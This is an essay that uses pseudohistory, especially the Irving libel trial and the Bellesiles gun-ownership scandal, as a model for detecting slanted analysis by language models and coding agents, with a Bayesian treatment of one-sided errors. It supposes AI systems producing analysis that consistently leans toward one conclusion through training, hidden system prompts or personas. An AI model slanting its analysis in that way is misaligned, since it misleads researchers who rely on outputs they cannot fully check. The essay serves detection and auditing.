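# Pseudohistory as a model for detecting slanted analysis by AI systems

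## What is pseudohistory, and how does it differ from bad history and honest revision?

Pseudohistory is writing about the past that imitates historical scholarship while distorting the record, usually for a political, religious or personal purpose in the present. Examples include Erich von Däniken's claim that visitors from space built the pyramids, the "Lost Cause" account of the American Civil War, which holds that the Confederacy fought for states' rights and not to keep slavery, and Holocaust denial. The English word goes back to at least 1815, but the practice is older. Around 1190 the chronicler William of Newburgh complained that Geoffrey of Monmouth, or others before him, had made up the deeds of King Arthur. Sheposh (2025), in *Pseudohistory*, nonetheless dates the first pseudohistorical work to 1882, when Ignatius Donnelly published a book arguing that Plato's Atlantis had been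 a real place. The late date makes some sense, because history had to become a discipline with recognisable habits before anyone could imitate them.

### Definitions

*Denying History* (Shermer and Grobman, 2009), a study of Holocaust deniers, defines pseudohistory as "the rewriting of the past for present personal or political purposes". The definition depends on the writer's purpose, which a reader cannot look up.

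Robert Todd Carroll lists eight criteria in The Skeptic's Dictionary's *pseudohistory* entry. Only one is purely about motive: pseudohistory is "on a mission, not a quest", meant to support a present-day political or religious agenda. Four are about the handling of evidence. Pseudohistorians read myths and sagas as literal truth, trust ancient historians even where logic or physical evidence contradicts them, cite the documents that fit while ignoring or explaining away the rest, and treat the mere possibility of something as reason enough to believe it. The other three are about rhetoric. Pseudohistorians often deny that historical truth exists, on the ground that nothing is absolutely certain. They often hold that all history is mythmaking, so rival accounts should be judged on moral or political merit rather than accuracy. They also often allege a conspiracy to suppress their findings.

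Carroll uses the word "often" in all three rhetorical criteria and in none of the others, so a work can lack those three features and still qualify as pseudohistory. Two of the four evidence criteria also refer to the author's agenda: the author picks documents that fit it, and accepts possibility as truth only where that suits it. A reader needs some idea of the agenda before applying those two criteria, which is awkward if the reader hoped to use them to discover it.

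A slant is a consistent lean in an author's errors, omissions or choices towards one conclusion, whatever the cause. An agenda is an undisclosed aim that explains a slant. A reader can observe a slant, given enough pages, but has to infer an agenda. Some writers don't require an agenda when they call something pseudohistory. Allchin (2004), in *Pseudohistory and Pseudoscience*, applies the term to stories that romanticise scientists and exaggerate the drama of their discoveries, because such stories start from real events but teach false ideas about how science works. These stories are slanted but have no obvious agenda, and Shermer and Grobman's definition would exclude most of them.

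### Bad history, negationism and revision

Honest mistakes do not count as pseudohistory. Historians work from incomplete evidence, and Sheposh exempts theories that later turn out wrong if their authors tried to weigh it properly. Charles Oman and John Fortescue, whose books dominated English-language writing on the Napoleonic wars, taught that French infantry attacked in heavy columns. Later studies of the battle of Maida (1806) argued that the French had fought in line there. If so, the older account was bad and perhaps careless history, but it can be explained without a hidden aim.

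Negationism is the denial or falsification of well-established events. The French historian Henry Rousso coined the term in 1987 to distinguish politically motivated denial of the Holocaust from legitimate research that revises what is known about it. In *The rise of ‘soft-core’ Holocaust denial*, the historian Deborah Lipstadt gives the example of *The Journal of Historical Review*, a scholarly-looking periodical in which deniers argued that there had been no plan to kill the Jews and that the gas chambers were imaginary. Negationism and pseudohistory overlap, but each can occur without the other. Von Däniken writes pseudohistory without denying any massacre, and a regime that burns books falsifies the record without imitating scholarship.

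Honest revision, which reinterprets the past in light of new evidence or arguments, is the ordinary work of historians. James McPherson, in a column as president of the American Historical Association (2003), called it "the lifeblood of historical scholarship" and recalled with distaste that Holocaust deniers in the 1970s had called themselves "revisionists". The National Endowment for the Humanities' *All History Is Revisionist History* includes the example of Thomas Jefferson, who was accused in his own lifetime of fathering children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. Historians long ignored the Hemings family's account, and the matter was settled only when geneticists could examine evidence from her living descendants.

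Honest revisers have a point of view, just as pseudohistorians do. The same essay for the National Endowment for the Humanities argues that historians can never fully keep their own hopes and views out of their work, and that shifts in perspective are the most common source of revision. Michael Gordin, a historian of science, concedes in History News Network's *Where Are the Pseudohistory Wars?* that the line between wrong history and pseudohistory is blurry, partly because historians tolerate much more disagreement than scientists do. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, based the distinction on conduct. When a document goes against the argument, a reputable historian amends or drops the argument, whereas a negationist suppresses the awkward passage or invents a reason to distrust the document.

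### What pseudohistory copies, and why it works

The footnote is the most obvious feature of scholarship for pseudohistory to copy. Immanuel Velikovsky's bestseller *Worlds in Collision* (1950) contains, by Gordin's count for History News Network, almost four hundred footnoted pages, all in support of the thesis that a comet nearly struck the Earth within human memory and then became the planet Venus. Pseudohistory can also imitate the use of archives. In the eighteenth century the Abbé Terrasson passed off his novel *Sethos* as a work drawn from unpublished memoirs of ancient Egypt. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has published a collection of hundreds of documents, some from the eleventh century, together with historical analysis by Vladimir Putin. Sheposh classes it as pseudohistory in the service of the war. A large number of genuine documents can make a conclusion look scholarly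 whether or not they support it.

A show of extra rigour is harder to detect, because an author who demands absolute certainty before accepting an unwelcome document, and finds ingenious reasons to doubt it, can look more careful than the historians who accept it. The pretence shows when the same author applies a much lower standard to documents that support their case.

All this persuades because footnotes let readers check the sources, but few do. Evans told the judge in a London courtroom in 2000 that the Holocaust denier David Irving had relied on readers lacking the time or expertise to study his sources, according to JTA, the Jewish news agency.

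In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate the trustworthiness of each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the citations with random links from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more, and five citations did no better than one. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%, and they counted as checking if they only held the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Answers whose random citations were checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers with no citations. However, few answers were checked, and participants may have been more likely to check answers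 they already doubted.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in everyday use. They collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. In a sample of 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285), but the link with irrelevant citations was almost as strong (0.273). These are correlations, and longer or better answers may simply have more citations of every kind.

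Readers can catch some citation problems, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. But a reader can spot that kind of mismatch without opening a source. Competent pseudohistory has tidy references, and its faults appear when a reader checks the sources themselves.

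### Believers or deceivers?

Writers disagree about whether pseudohistorians believe what they write. Sheposh says they typically do, and that they think the accepted record is corrupt or mistaken and select evidence out of conviction. Evans, after going through Irving's sources, told the court of a "sheer depth of duplicity", while Irving, according to JTA, described himself as "scrupulously fair". Sheposh and Evans have different people in mind, since Sheposh writes mostly about lost continents and ancient astronauts, while Evans writes about Irving's treatment of the Third Reich. Both descriptions may also fit the same person, who starts out with a sincere belief and later cheats to support it.

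Whether pseudohistory requires deception determines what an investigator has to prove. If it does, the investigator must show both that the text is slanted and what the author knew. If sincere conviction can do the same damage, the main evidence is the pattern in the text. The second view is easier to apply to an author, such as an AI system, that may not believe anything.

### Language models and agents

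A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

Three things shape what comes out:

- **Training** sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix those probabilities. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well, and then adjust them further using example answers, human ratings and graded tasks. A lean can enter from what the texts happen to contain, or from what the developers and raters reward.
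- **A system prompt** is a block of standing instructions that the company or operator places ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can set a tone, rule out subjects or favour certain sources without any change to the weights.
- **A persona** is a character or set of beliefs that the model adopts because instructions, or the drift of a conversation, lead it there. A model with instructions to answer as a Confederate veteran will give a different account of 1861 from one with instructions to answer as a schoolteacher.

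Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. Within a conversation, the model works from the text so far, and the next conversation starts without that text. Unless a product saves notes and inserts them later, as some do, the model starts each conversation from the same state. A persistent agenda is one that stays the same across conversations, tasks and wordings. A historian with a cause carries it from book to book, but a model can have a persistent agenda only if its weights, standing instructions or saved notes carry it over.

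An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to decide its next step. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how a coding agent, which can read files and write and run programs, does empirical research. A researcher who wants to know how the minimum wage affects employment puts the datasets in a folder and states the question in as much or as little detail as she likes. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises its estimates and chooses one to report. Along the way, it may choose whether to study teenagers or adults, which records to drop and how to define the outcome. This sequence of choices is the analysis path, and the researcher may see only the reported estimate.

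### How much analysis researchers already delegate

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) has the fullest figures. It reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists that Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran in February and March 2026. Of the respondents, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was highest among economists (39%), followed by political scientists (25%), and was 6% or lower in public health, communication and education. Among the agent users, 97% had AI write code for analysing data, while only a third of all AI users had ever had it draft prose. Researchers therefore most readily hand over the work in which analytical choices are made.

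The 20% is probably too high for the profession as a whole at that date, because Anthropic, which sells the most popular of these agents, recruited respondents for a study that offered free access to its models. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, found that about 2.1% of scientists with linked profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub used Anthropic's agent in February 2026, with economists and social scientists highest at up to 3.4%. That count underestimates the use of agents overall because it covers only one product. Simpler chatbots are much more common. In APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), which had 322 responses from the policy research community, more than 80% of respondents used general-purpose AI assistants, and nearly two-thirds used them at least weekly. Use of agents has probably grown since. Yang projected about 10% by the end of 2026 if the rate of growth held.

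Lyttelton and his co-authors raise the possibility that AI's analytical habits will shape what people believe about the economy and society. Readers of an AI analysis, much like readers of a heavily footnoted history, can see all the supporting material but don't have time to check it. Historians have had some success in exposing slanted scholarship in heavily footnoted works. Do their methods also help to expose slanted analysis by AI?

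## How did a court establish that a historian had slanted the record on purpose?

The best-documented case of historians exposing slanted scholarship arose from a libel suit. In 1996 David Irving, who had written some thirty books, mostly on the Second World War, sued Deborah Lipstadt and her British publisher, Penguin Books. Her book *Denying the Holocaust* had called him a dangerous spokesman for Holocaust denial who bent historical evidence to suit his politics. The High Court in London heard the case between 11 January and 15 March 2000, and Irving represented himself. On 11 April the judge, Charles Gray, who sat without a jury, found for Lipstadt and Penguin.

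Irving was harder to expose than most pseudohistorians because his reputation and footnotes gave readers little cause for suspicion. He had no degree and had never held an academic post, but he had found documents that professional historians had missed, often by visiting the widows of German generals to collect diaries and letters. The military historian John Keegan told the court that he still considered *Hitler's War* one of two outstanding books on the Second World War.

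### Why the defence had to prove intent

English libel law presumes that a defamatory statement is false, so Lipstadt and Penguin had to prove that Irving was not an honest historian. Evans (2003) explained in *The Holocaust in Court*, a lecture on his part in the trial, that in the United States Irving would have had to show that Lipstadt's statements were both false and malicious. Evans thought this was why Irving waited for the British edition before suing. Lipstadt had written too plainly for the defence to argue that her words did not mean what Irving said they meant, or that they did him no damage. The only plea left was justification, which is that the words were true.

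The defence had to justify what an ordinary reader would take Lipstadt to mean. In *Trial Judgement*, Gray held that she had accused Irving of distorting evidence and manipulating documents "to serve his own purpose" of exonerating Hitler. Errors alone, however many, would not have proved that charge, so the defence had to show both that Irving had misrepresented the record and that he had done it because of his beliefs. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, as is ordinary in civil cases, but Gray accepted that a graver allegation calls for stronger evidence, and he regarded this one as grave.

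### From the footnote to the document

The lawsuit gave the defence access to material that no book reviewer has. Each side in a libel case must disclose the relevant documents it holds, and when Irving's first batch contained little, the defence obtained court orders for more. Irving had to hand over at least 250 recordings of his speeches, thirty years of private diaries, his research notes, transcripts of his interviews with old Nazis, letters to his publishers and a log of his telephone calls. Evans had about eighteen months and the help of two doctoral students. They visited or wrote to archives in Moscow, Berlin, Munich and Washington, and for the Dresden book alone they set out to collect all thirty-two English and German editions. Wendie Schneider (2001) puts Penguin's spending on the research at £2.5 million in *Past Imperfect*, a case note for the *Yale Law Journal*.

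Evans's 740-page expert report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, describes a simple procedure. His team took a statement in one of Irving's books and followed its footnote to the original document, which was nearly always in German. They checked Irving's translation, read what he had left out, and compared the document with others about the same event. Historians seldom check one another's work this way because it takes so long and they assume that a colleague's footnotes are broadly reliable. Irving's account of Kristallnacht, the anti-Jewish pogrom of November 1938, fills eleven pages in his biography of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Evans needed more than seventy pages to examine that account.

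Nobody could check thirty books in this way, so the team's choice of passages mattered a great deal. They started with what Irving considered his best evidence, a "chain of documents" that he said proved Hitler had neither known nor approved of the persecution and murder of the Jews. They added the bombing of Dresden as a control, to find out whether Irving distorted evidence only when writing about Hitler. They also examined his use of interviews with Hitler's adjutants, which others had singled out as a strength of his research.

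This design was sensible because a critic who searches thirty books for mistakes will find some in anyone's work. But the sample was not random. Irving had assembled these documents to clear Hitler, so his mistakes were most likely to favour Hitler here, which is why the Dresden control mattered. Evans reported finding no legitimate historical method in any part of the sample. The judge was more generous and credited Irving, as a military historian, with "thorough and painstaking research".

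### Three claims traced to their sources

British bombers attacked Dresden on the nights of 13 and 14 February 1945. In the first edition of his book on the raid, in 1963, Irving mentioned a "spurious" German order that gave a death toll of 202,040 and an expected final toll of 250,000. In November 1964 he saw a copy of the order, *Tagesbefehl* (order of the day) No. 47, at the home of a Dresden photographer. The city archivist, who was also there, told him it was an obvious forgery. The photographer's wife typed him a copy, which had no official stamp. Within weeks Irving assured the Provost of Coventry Cathedral that he had no doubt the order was authentic, and that he had obtained it from the medical officer responsible for disposing of the victims' bodies.

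Evidence against the order then accumulated. According to Gray, the doctor wrote to Irving in January 1965 that he had never held that post and had heard the numbers only at third hand. The next month Theo Miller, who had kept the tally of corpses for the city's clearing staff, wrote that his records showed 30,000 dead and that the total could not exceed 36,000. Irving never mentioned Miller in print, and he told the court that Miller might have been fantasising. In 1966 Irving printed the order in an appendix to a new edition without expressing any doubt about it.

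In May 1966 Irving received a copy of a Berlin police report from March 1945, which gave 18,375 dead so far and an expected total of 25,000. To his credit he publicised it in a letter to *The Times*, but he then told his Italian publisher not to attach too much importance to the new figures. In 1977 the historian Bergander got a copy of the real order from a former member of the Dresden police. Its figures were 20,204 dead and 25,000 expected, so a forger had apparently added a zero to each. Irving told journalists in 1989 that the raid had killed between 100,000 and 250,000 people, and his 1995 edition still put the death toll at 50,000 to 100,000.

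A careful reader could have doubted the forged order without doing archival research. Evans pointed out that comparable raids had killed 1% to 3.3% of a city's population, whereas 250,000 dead would have been 20% to 30% of Dresden's.

Irving's treatment of the shootings at Riga was more subtle, because his source was genuine. On 30 November 1941 a train of Jews deported from Berlin arrived in the city, and the SS shot them along with thousands of local Jews. A German officer named Bruns, who had been stationed there, described the killings to fellow prisoners in 1945 without knowing he was being recorded. He said that a junior officer, Altemeyer, had told him the Berlin Jews were to die on Hitler's orders. Altemeyer later showed him a new order that prohibited mass shootings "on that scale" and required future ones to "be carried out more discreetly".

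Bruns had described an order to kill, followed by an order to kill more discreetly. In the introduction to the American edition of *Hitler's War*, Irving reported only Hitler's "renewed orders that such mass murders were to stop forthwith". At the trial Irving agreed that Bruns was generally credible, partly because of the secret recording, but dismissed the words about discretion as a sneering aside by Altemeyer. Gray found no adequate reason for accepting one half of Bruns's sentence and not the other, and concluded that Irving had "perverted the sense of Bruns's account".

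The third claim depends on one word in the handwritten telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. His entry for 1 December 1941 includes the line *Verwaltungsführer der SS* and, indented beneath it, *haben zu bleiben*, which together mean "administrative leaders of the SS have to stay". Irving read *haben* (have) as *Juden* (Jews). In the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War*, he wrote that Himmler had ordered Jews to "stay where they are", out of the way of the killing.

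Evans did not believe this misreading was an accident. There is no full stop after "SS", the indentation ties the second line to the first, and the first line makes no sense with *Juden* in place of *haben*. Irving answered that the two words look alike in the old German script and that Himmler's writing was very indistinct. The judge agreed that the log was hard to decipher, and he later said this misreading might have been a simple mistake. He did not think it trivial, because such an order would have protected a great many people.

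In the log's entry for the previous day, Himmler had noted a call about the train to Riga: *Judentransport aus Berlin. Keine Liquidierung* (transport of Jews from Berlin, no liquidation). Irving presented this in 1977 as "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. Nothing in the log shows that the instruction came from Hitler, and it concerned only one train. Irving told the court that he had misread the word for "transport" as a plural. He then had to admit that he had transcribed it correctly, in the singular, in a 1974 letter. He changed his explanation and said he had taken the word to mean "transportation". Without the letter, his first excuse would have been about as plausible as the one for *haben*.

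### Seven rules for a conscientious historian

Gray repeatedly measured Irving against what an "objective historian" would have done, a standard with no legal precedent. He never wrote it out as a test. Schneider extracted one from his criticisms and from Evans's summary of good practice. She preferred to call it the standard of the "conscientious historian", and proposed that American courts apply it to historians who testify as experts. It has seven rules, and she tied each to something Irving had done:

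1. Treat sources with appropriate reservations. Irving took crime figures about Jews in Berlin from Kurt Daluege, a committed Nazi, without any warning to the reader.
2. Do not dismiss counter-evidence without scholarly consideration. On Kristallnacht he relied on what Hitler's adjutants told him decades later, against telegrams and a diary from the time.
3. Be even-handed with evidence and do not cherry-pick. The Riga order is her example.
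4. Mark speculation clearly as speculation. Irving offered Himmler's note about the Berlin train as proof.
5. Do not mistranslate documents or mislead by leaving out parts of them. He did both with Hitler's recorded remarks about the Jews.
6. Weigh the authenticity of every account, and not just of those that contradict the favoured view. He failed to do this with the Dresden order.
7. Take into account the motives of the people in the past. He ignored what Hitler was trying to achieve in meetings with the Romanian and Hungarian leaders in 1943.

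All seven rules concern the handling of evidence, and a lazy or gullible historian could break every one. Repeatedly breaking them in favor of the same conclusion shows that the work is slanted, but not why.

### From misrepresentation to intent

Gray first examined nineteen passages that the defence had selected, along with Irving's wider portrayal of Hitler, his claims about Auschwitz and his book on Dresden. He found the criticisms of the nineteen passages "almost invariably well-founded", but expressly left the question of Irving's reasons for later.

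The defence had to discredit Irving's historical work before his motives could count against him. Irving later applied, without success, for permission to appeal. Giving the judgment of the Court of Appeal, Pill agreed in *Appeal* with Irving's counsel that if the defence had failed to discredit the work, "their case cannot be made by proving a motivation, however unattractive". A bigot may write accurate history, so his bigotry is not evidence of errors that nobody has found.

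In paragraph 13.138, the judge asked whether Irving had misrepresented the evidence out of an ideological desire to show Hitler in a favourable light. He did not have to decide whether Irving privately believed that Hitler was innocent, because someone who doctors documents to support a sincere belief still does so deliberately. He could therefore leave open the old question of whether pseudohistorians are believers or deceivers. Irving denied any intent and there was no confession, so the judge had to infer Irving's motive from the circumstances, and he gave six grounds for his inference.

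The judge began with convergence, the tendency of an author's mistakes to favour the same side. He acknowledged that historians misread and overlook things. But in the vast majority of the passages where he had upheld the criticism, Irving's errors flattered Hitler or moved blame onto others, and he had seen no case in which a mistake counted against Hitler. The inflated death toll for Dresden also fitted the pattern, because it let Irving compare the victims of Allied bombing with the Jews killed in the camps. If the errors had been genuine, "one would not expect to find this consistency". The judge accepted the pattern as "a cogent reason for supposing that the evidence has been deliberately slanted", though he did not estimate how unlikely it would be for an honest but careless author to produce it.

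Some of the errors also seemed to the judge too gross to be innocent. His examples included Irving's rejection of the evidence for gas chambers at Auschwitz, his claim that Hitler lost interest in antisemitism on coming to power, and his continued use of the forged Dresden order. This argument works only against an author who knows better. The judge called Irving's knowledge of the war "unparalleled", and Evans had already argued that someone who knew the sources so well could not plead ignorance.

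Irving's explanations under cross-examination did not help him. He said he had left out a witness's testimony from Hitler's 1924 trial because it was too long, but it came to no more than five pages. He said Bruns's report of an order from Hitler would "bore the pants off an audience". He blamed his editor for keeping the *haben* mistake in a later edition after Irving knew of it. The judge reasonably allowed that it is hard to account for choices made decades ago, and one weak excuse would prove little, but he relied on the number of weak excuses.

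Double standards are perhaps the most useful of the six grounds, because a reader can test for them using only the sources. Irving argued strenuously that a letter of June 1943 on the capacity of the ovens at Auschwitz was a forgery, although Gray saw little reason to doubt its authenticity. Yet Irving accepted without question the Schlegelberger note, an undated, unsigned copy that reported second-hand that Hitler wanted to postpone the Jewish question until after the war. He called it a "high-level diamond document". He was also very sceptical of survivors and camp officials who described the gas chambers, but showed very little scepticism towards Hitler's adjutants. Gray noted in Irving's favour that he had met many of the adjutants and could form his own view of them, but still found the contrast remarkable.

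Irving also made concessions during the trial and then took some of them back. Before the trial, he had maintained that the Nazis used gas vans at the Chelmno camp only on a limited, experimental basis. In court he accepted that they had used them systematically and had murdered 97,000 Jews there in one fairly short period. He conceded that Hitler had sanctioned the mass shootings in the East, then partly withdrew this, and he said he had made several of his admissions to speed up the trial. The judge saw the retractions as a sign that Irving was determined to keep to his preferred version of history whether or not the evidence supported it. Irving's counsel argued on appeal that the admissions showed objectivity. An honest historian does concede when the evidence is against him, but the retractions are harder to reconcile with that reading.

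The judge's last ground for finding intent came from evidence outside Irving's books. From Irving's speeches, diaries and associates, the judge found that Irving was an antisemite and a racist who mixed regularly with neo-Nazis, and that he had a political agenda. The judge was careful to avoid guilt by association, dismissing many of the alleged links as tenuous and giving most weight to Irving's own words. He also said that if this evidence had shown Irving to be a dispassionate student of the period, it would have weighed heavily against a finding of intent.

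Taking the six grounds together, the judge held that the falsification was "for the most part" deliberate, and rejected innocent error, misinterpretation and incompetence as explanations. Three of the grounds (the convergence, the gross errors and the double standards) came largely from comparing Irving's work with its sources. The other three depended on questioning Irving in court and on decades of his speeches and diaries, whereas a language model has no private diary that could serve as evidence.

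### What the defence failed to prove

The defence lost several points, including Lipstadt's claims that Irving had violated an agreement with a Moscow archive and might have damaged the glass plates that held Goebbels's diaries. In 1992 Irving slipped some plates out of the archive, hid them on waste ground for an afternoon and had them copied overnight. He took others to England for laboratory tests. He admitted that he had acted "illicitly". But Gray found neither a breach of agreement nor a real risk of damage, because the arrangement was verbal and vague, the archive had no copying facilities, and Irving had packed the plates carefully. Gray added that the episode had no bearing on Irving's conduct as a historian.

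A charge about the Dresden statistics also failed. Evans accused Irving of citing a government statistician, Dr Sperling, for a death toll of 120,000 to 150,000 when Sperling's considered estimate was 60,000. Irving produced a letter in which Sperling had given the higher figures, and the judge accepted Irving's reason for using them.

The defence also accused Irving of suppressing a widow's account of how Hitler had reacted to a protest about the Riga shootings. The account appears on page 98 of a book Irving owned, and markings in his copy suggested he had read as far as page 104, but he said he had not read that passage. The omission could be evidence of intent only if Irving had known of the account, and the judge was not persuaded that he had. The judge also thought that in any case Irving could reasonably discount third-hand evidence that came through an admiral hostile to Hitler.

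Lipstadt and Penguin did not try to prove some other claims, such as that Irving had agreed to speak at a conference alongside representatives of Hezbollah. They still won, because under section 5 of the Defamation Act 1952 a defence of justification can succeed even if some charges are unproved, as long as those charges do not materially add to the harm that the proved charges do to the claimant's reputation.

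### Was the court judging history?

Some commentators who welcomed the result were uneasy about the judge's reasoning. Schneider cites the historian Tony Judt, who asked in *The New York Times* what had become of the "objectivity" dilemma, and the journalist Anne McElvoy, who wrote in *The Independent* that the judge was on "marshy ground" if political activism could disqualify someone as an objective historian. Historians doubt that anyone writes without a point of view, so it seems odd for a judge to enforce objectivity.

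McElvoy's worry is serious, but it does not describe what the judge, Gray, did. He considered Irving's politics only after finding, on other evidence, that Irving had misrepresented his sources. He also said at the outset that he was assessing only how Irving had treated the available evidence, and that it was not his job to find what had happened under the Nazis. Schneider therefore suggests that the trial was about method, not history. Her word "conscientious" also avoids some of the difficulty, because a historian can have strong opinions and still quote an order in full.

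The separation is not perfect. The judge needed some view of how many people had died in Dresden to call Miller a credible witness or Irving's figures baseless, and he conceded that the distinction might be a fine one. He also depended on experts whom one side had hired. Evans has pointed out that he was paid by the hour whatever he concluded, but he also acknowledged that the defence could have declined to call him if it disliked his report, so an unfavourable report might never have reached the court. The main safeguard was that Irving could cross-examine Evans, which he did at length. The experts Irving called did not dispute Evans's criticisms.

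The standard leaves room for honest disagreement. The Court of Appeal accepted that the defence had to show not only that the weight of evidence was against Irving, but that nobody could honestly have held his views on the evidence available when he wrote. Evans illustrates the difference with the debate over when the Nazi leadership decided to exterminate the Jews of Europe. Historians have argued for dates from early 1941 to the spring of 1942, and the documents are too patchy to settle the matter. But they do rule out January 1933, January 1943, and the conclusion that no such decision was ever taken. A judge can tell that a writer has gone outside those limits without deciding which date is right.

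## When do one-sided errors point to an agenda?

The judge in the Irving case did not quantify how strongly one-sided errors point to an agenda. A short calculation can, but an investigator has to check several things before trusting the result.

### The calculation

Suppose an auditor finds *n* errors in a book and can say which side each one favours. An honest author's errors fall like coin tosses, favouring a given side with probability 0.5. A slanted author's errors favour the preferred side with probability 0.9. If *k* of the *n* errors favour that side, the pattern is more probable from the slanted author than from the honest one by a factor of

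(0.9 / 0.5)^k × (0.1 / 0.5)^(n − k) = 1.8^k × 0.2^(n − k)

Each error on the suspected side multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, and each error on the other side divides it by 5. If all 20 errors are on the suspected side, the ratio is 1.8^20, or about 127,000 to 1.

The probability that the author is slanted also depends on how common slanted authors are. If 1 in 100 is slanted, the odds that this author is slanted are 1 to 99 before anyone reads the book. Multiplying those odds by 127,000 raises them to nearly 1,300 to 1.

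| Errors favouring one side, out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of slant, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 127,000 | over 99.9% |
| 18 | about 1,600 | 94% |
| 16 | about 19 | 16% |
| 14 | about 0.24 | 0.2% |

A few exceptions make a great difference. If 14 of 20 errors point the same way, the evidence favours an honest author by about 4 to 1, but only because an author with a slant of 0.9 would be expected to make well over 14 errors in that direction. If we assume a milder slant of 0.7, the same 14 errors favour slant by about 5 to 1. The 0.9 is a guess, and it matters most when the record is mixed.

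### How the number goes wrong

Multiplying by 1.8 for each error is valid only if the errors are independent. An author who misreads one column heading may print a dozen wrong figures that all lean the same way, and an auditor who counts each figure separately is counting the same mistake twelve times. If 20 errors come from three independent mistakes, the ratio is 1.8^3, or about 6 to 1. This raises a starting probability of slant of 1 in 100 to just under 6%.

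The auditor can also create the pattern. Someone who looks only for errors favouring one side will find 20 out of 20 whoever wrote the book, so the ratio is 1 and the count shows only that the book has errors. Missing most of the errors on the other side weakens the evidence nearly as much. If the auditor catches every error on the suspected side but only one in ten on the other, about 91% of an honest author's recorded errors will favour the suspected side, compared with about 99% of a slanted author's. A run of 20 then favours slant by only about 5 to 1. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the passages before knowing what is wrong with them and then recording every error.

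Honest errors don't always split evenly, either. A careless count of the birds in a wood will usually come out low, because the counter overlooks more birds than he realizes, and a low count suits anyone who believes that birds are disappearing. If 80% of honest errors lean that way, finding that 20 out of 20 errors do gives a ratio of (0.9 / 0.8)^20, or about 11 to 1. If 90% of honest errors lean that way, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the direction of the errors isn't evidence either way.

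### Why the same pattern fits a believer and a liar

Even a sound count of one-sided errors shows only that a work is slanted, not that its author meant to mislead. An author who sincerely believes a thesis will accept convenient documents too quickly, misread ambiguous ones in its favour and stop checking once the answer looks right. An author who knows the thesis is false will make similar errors on purpose. If 90% of the errors favour the thesis in both cases, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and counting more errors will not help to tell them apart.

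Suppose that 100 of 10,000 authors are slanted, 80 of them believers and 20 deceivers, and that every author makes 20 errors. About 12 of the slanted authors will make all 20 in favour of their own side, and almost certainly none of the other 9,900 will make all 20 in favour of a side named in advance. An auditor who finds such a record can be confident of slant. But about ten of those 12 authors will be believers and two deceivers, the same proportions as among all the slanted authors, so an investigator needs evidence of what the author knew to tell which kind the author is. An AI system can also be slanted without anyone intending it, and the errors alone won't show whether anyone did.

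### *Arming America*

In *Arming America* (2000), Michael Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued that few Americans owned guns until shortly before the Civil War. His most striking evidence came from probate inventories, lists of belongings that appraisers drew up after a death. He reported that only 14.7% of inventories from 1765 to 1790 included a gun. In 2001 the book won the Bancroft Prize, the most prestigious award for writing on American history.

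James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, went back to the inventories with Justin Heather. In *Fall from Grace* (2002), Lindgren reports that every other study he could find had put gun ownership in early probate records between 40% and 79%. Bellesiles had misclassified over 60% of the inventories from Providence, Rhode Island. He counted women as men, and he claimed to have searched 186 wills for guns when about a hundred of those people had left no will. In Vermont, he found 45 estates with guns and missed 70.

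Other scholars rechecked other kinds of evidence. Bellesiles wrote that the courts of Plymouth Colony had heard no homicide cases in forty-six years. Randolph Roth found eleven homicides in the published records Bellesiles had cited, and every forty-six-year period included at least one. Robert Churchill found that Bellesiles had reported militia companies as lacking guns when they lacked only ammunition.

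Many historians had attributed the attack on the book to ideology. According to Christianity Today (2002), Lindgren and Heather's counts changed the debate. Lindgren was also hard to accuse of partisanship, since he disliked guns and his earlier writing had leaned towards gun control. He thought "how systematically the errors are in the direction of the thesis" was unprecedented in such a prominent book.

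Lindgren catalogued more than 200 documents that Bellesiles had misread, but the errors were not all independent. More than 170 of the documents are probate records from Providence and Vermont, and many of the errors in reading them had common causes. The pattern's likelihood ratio is therefore smaller than the 52-digit number that 200 independent errors, all on one side, would give.

Emory appointed three outside scholars, Stanley Katz, Hanna Gray and Laurel Thatcher Ulrich, to investigate. In *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles* (2002), they found that Bellesiles had collected the Vermont data in the 1980s for a different project, on printed forms that had no category for guns. He noted guns as he came across them, sometimes in the margin. In Providence he had confused wills with inventories, and he had written down first initials instead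 of names, which hid which people were women. A few bad habits could therefore explain most of the catalogued errors.

Careless errors can also lean one way. A hurried reader of a long inventory is far more likely to overlook a gun than to invent one, so almost any careless count would have helped Bellesiles's argument. His claims about the condition of the guns are stronger evidence of an agenda. He wrote that 53% of the guns in frontier inventories were listed as broken or defective, while Lindgren and Heather's count, still incomplete, put the share below 15%. Carelessness should have lowered his figure, because it is easier to miss the word "old" than to add it.

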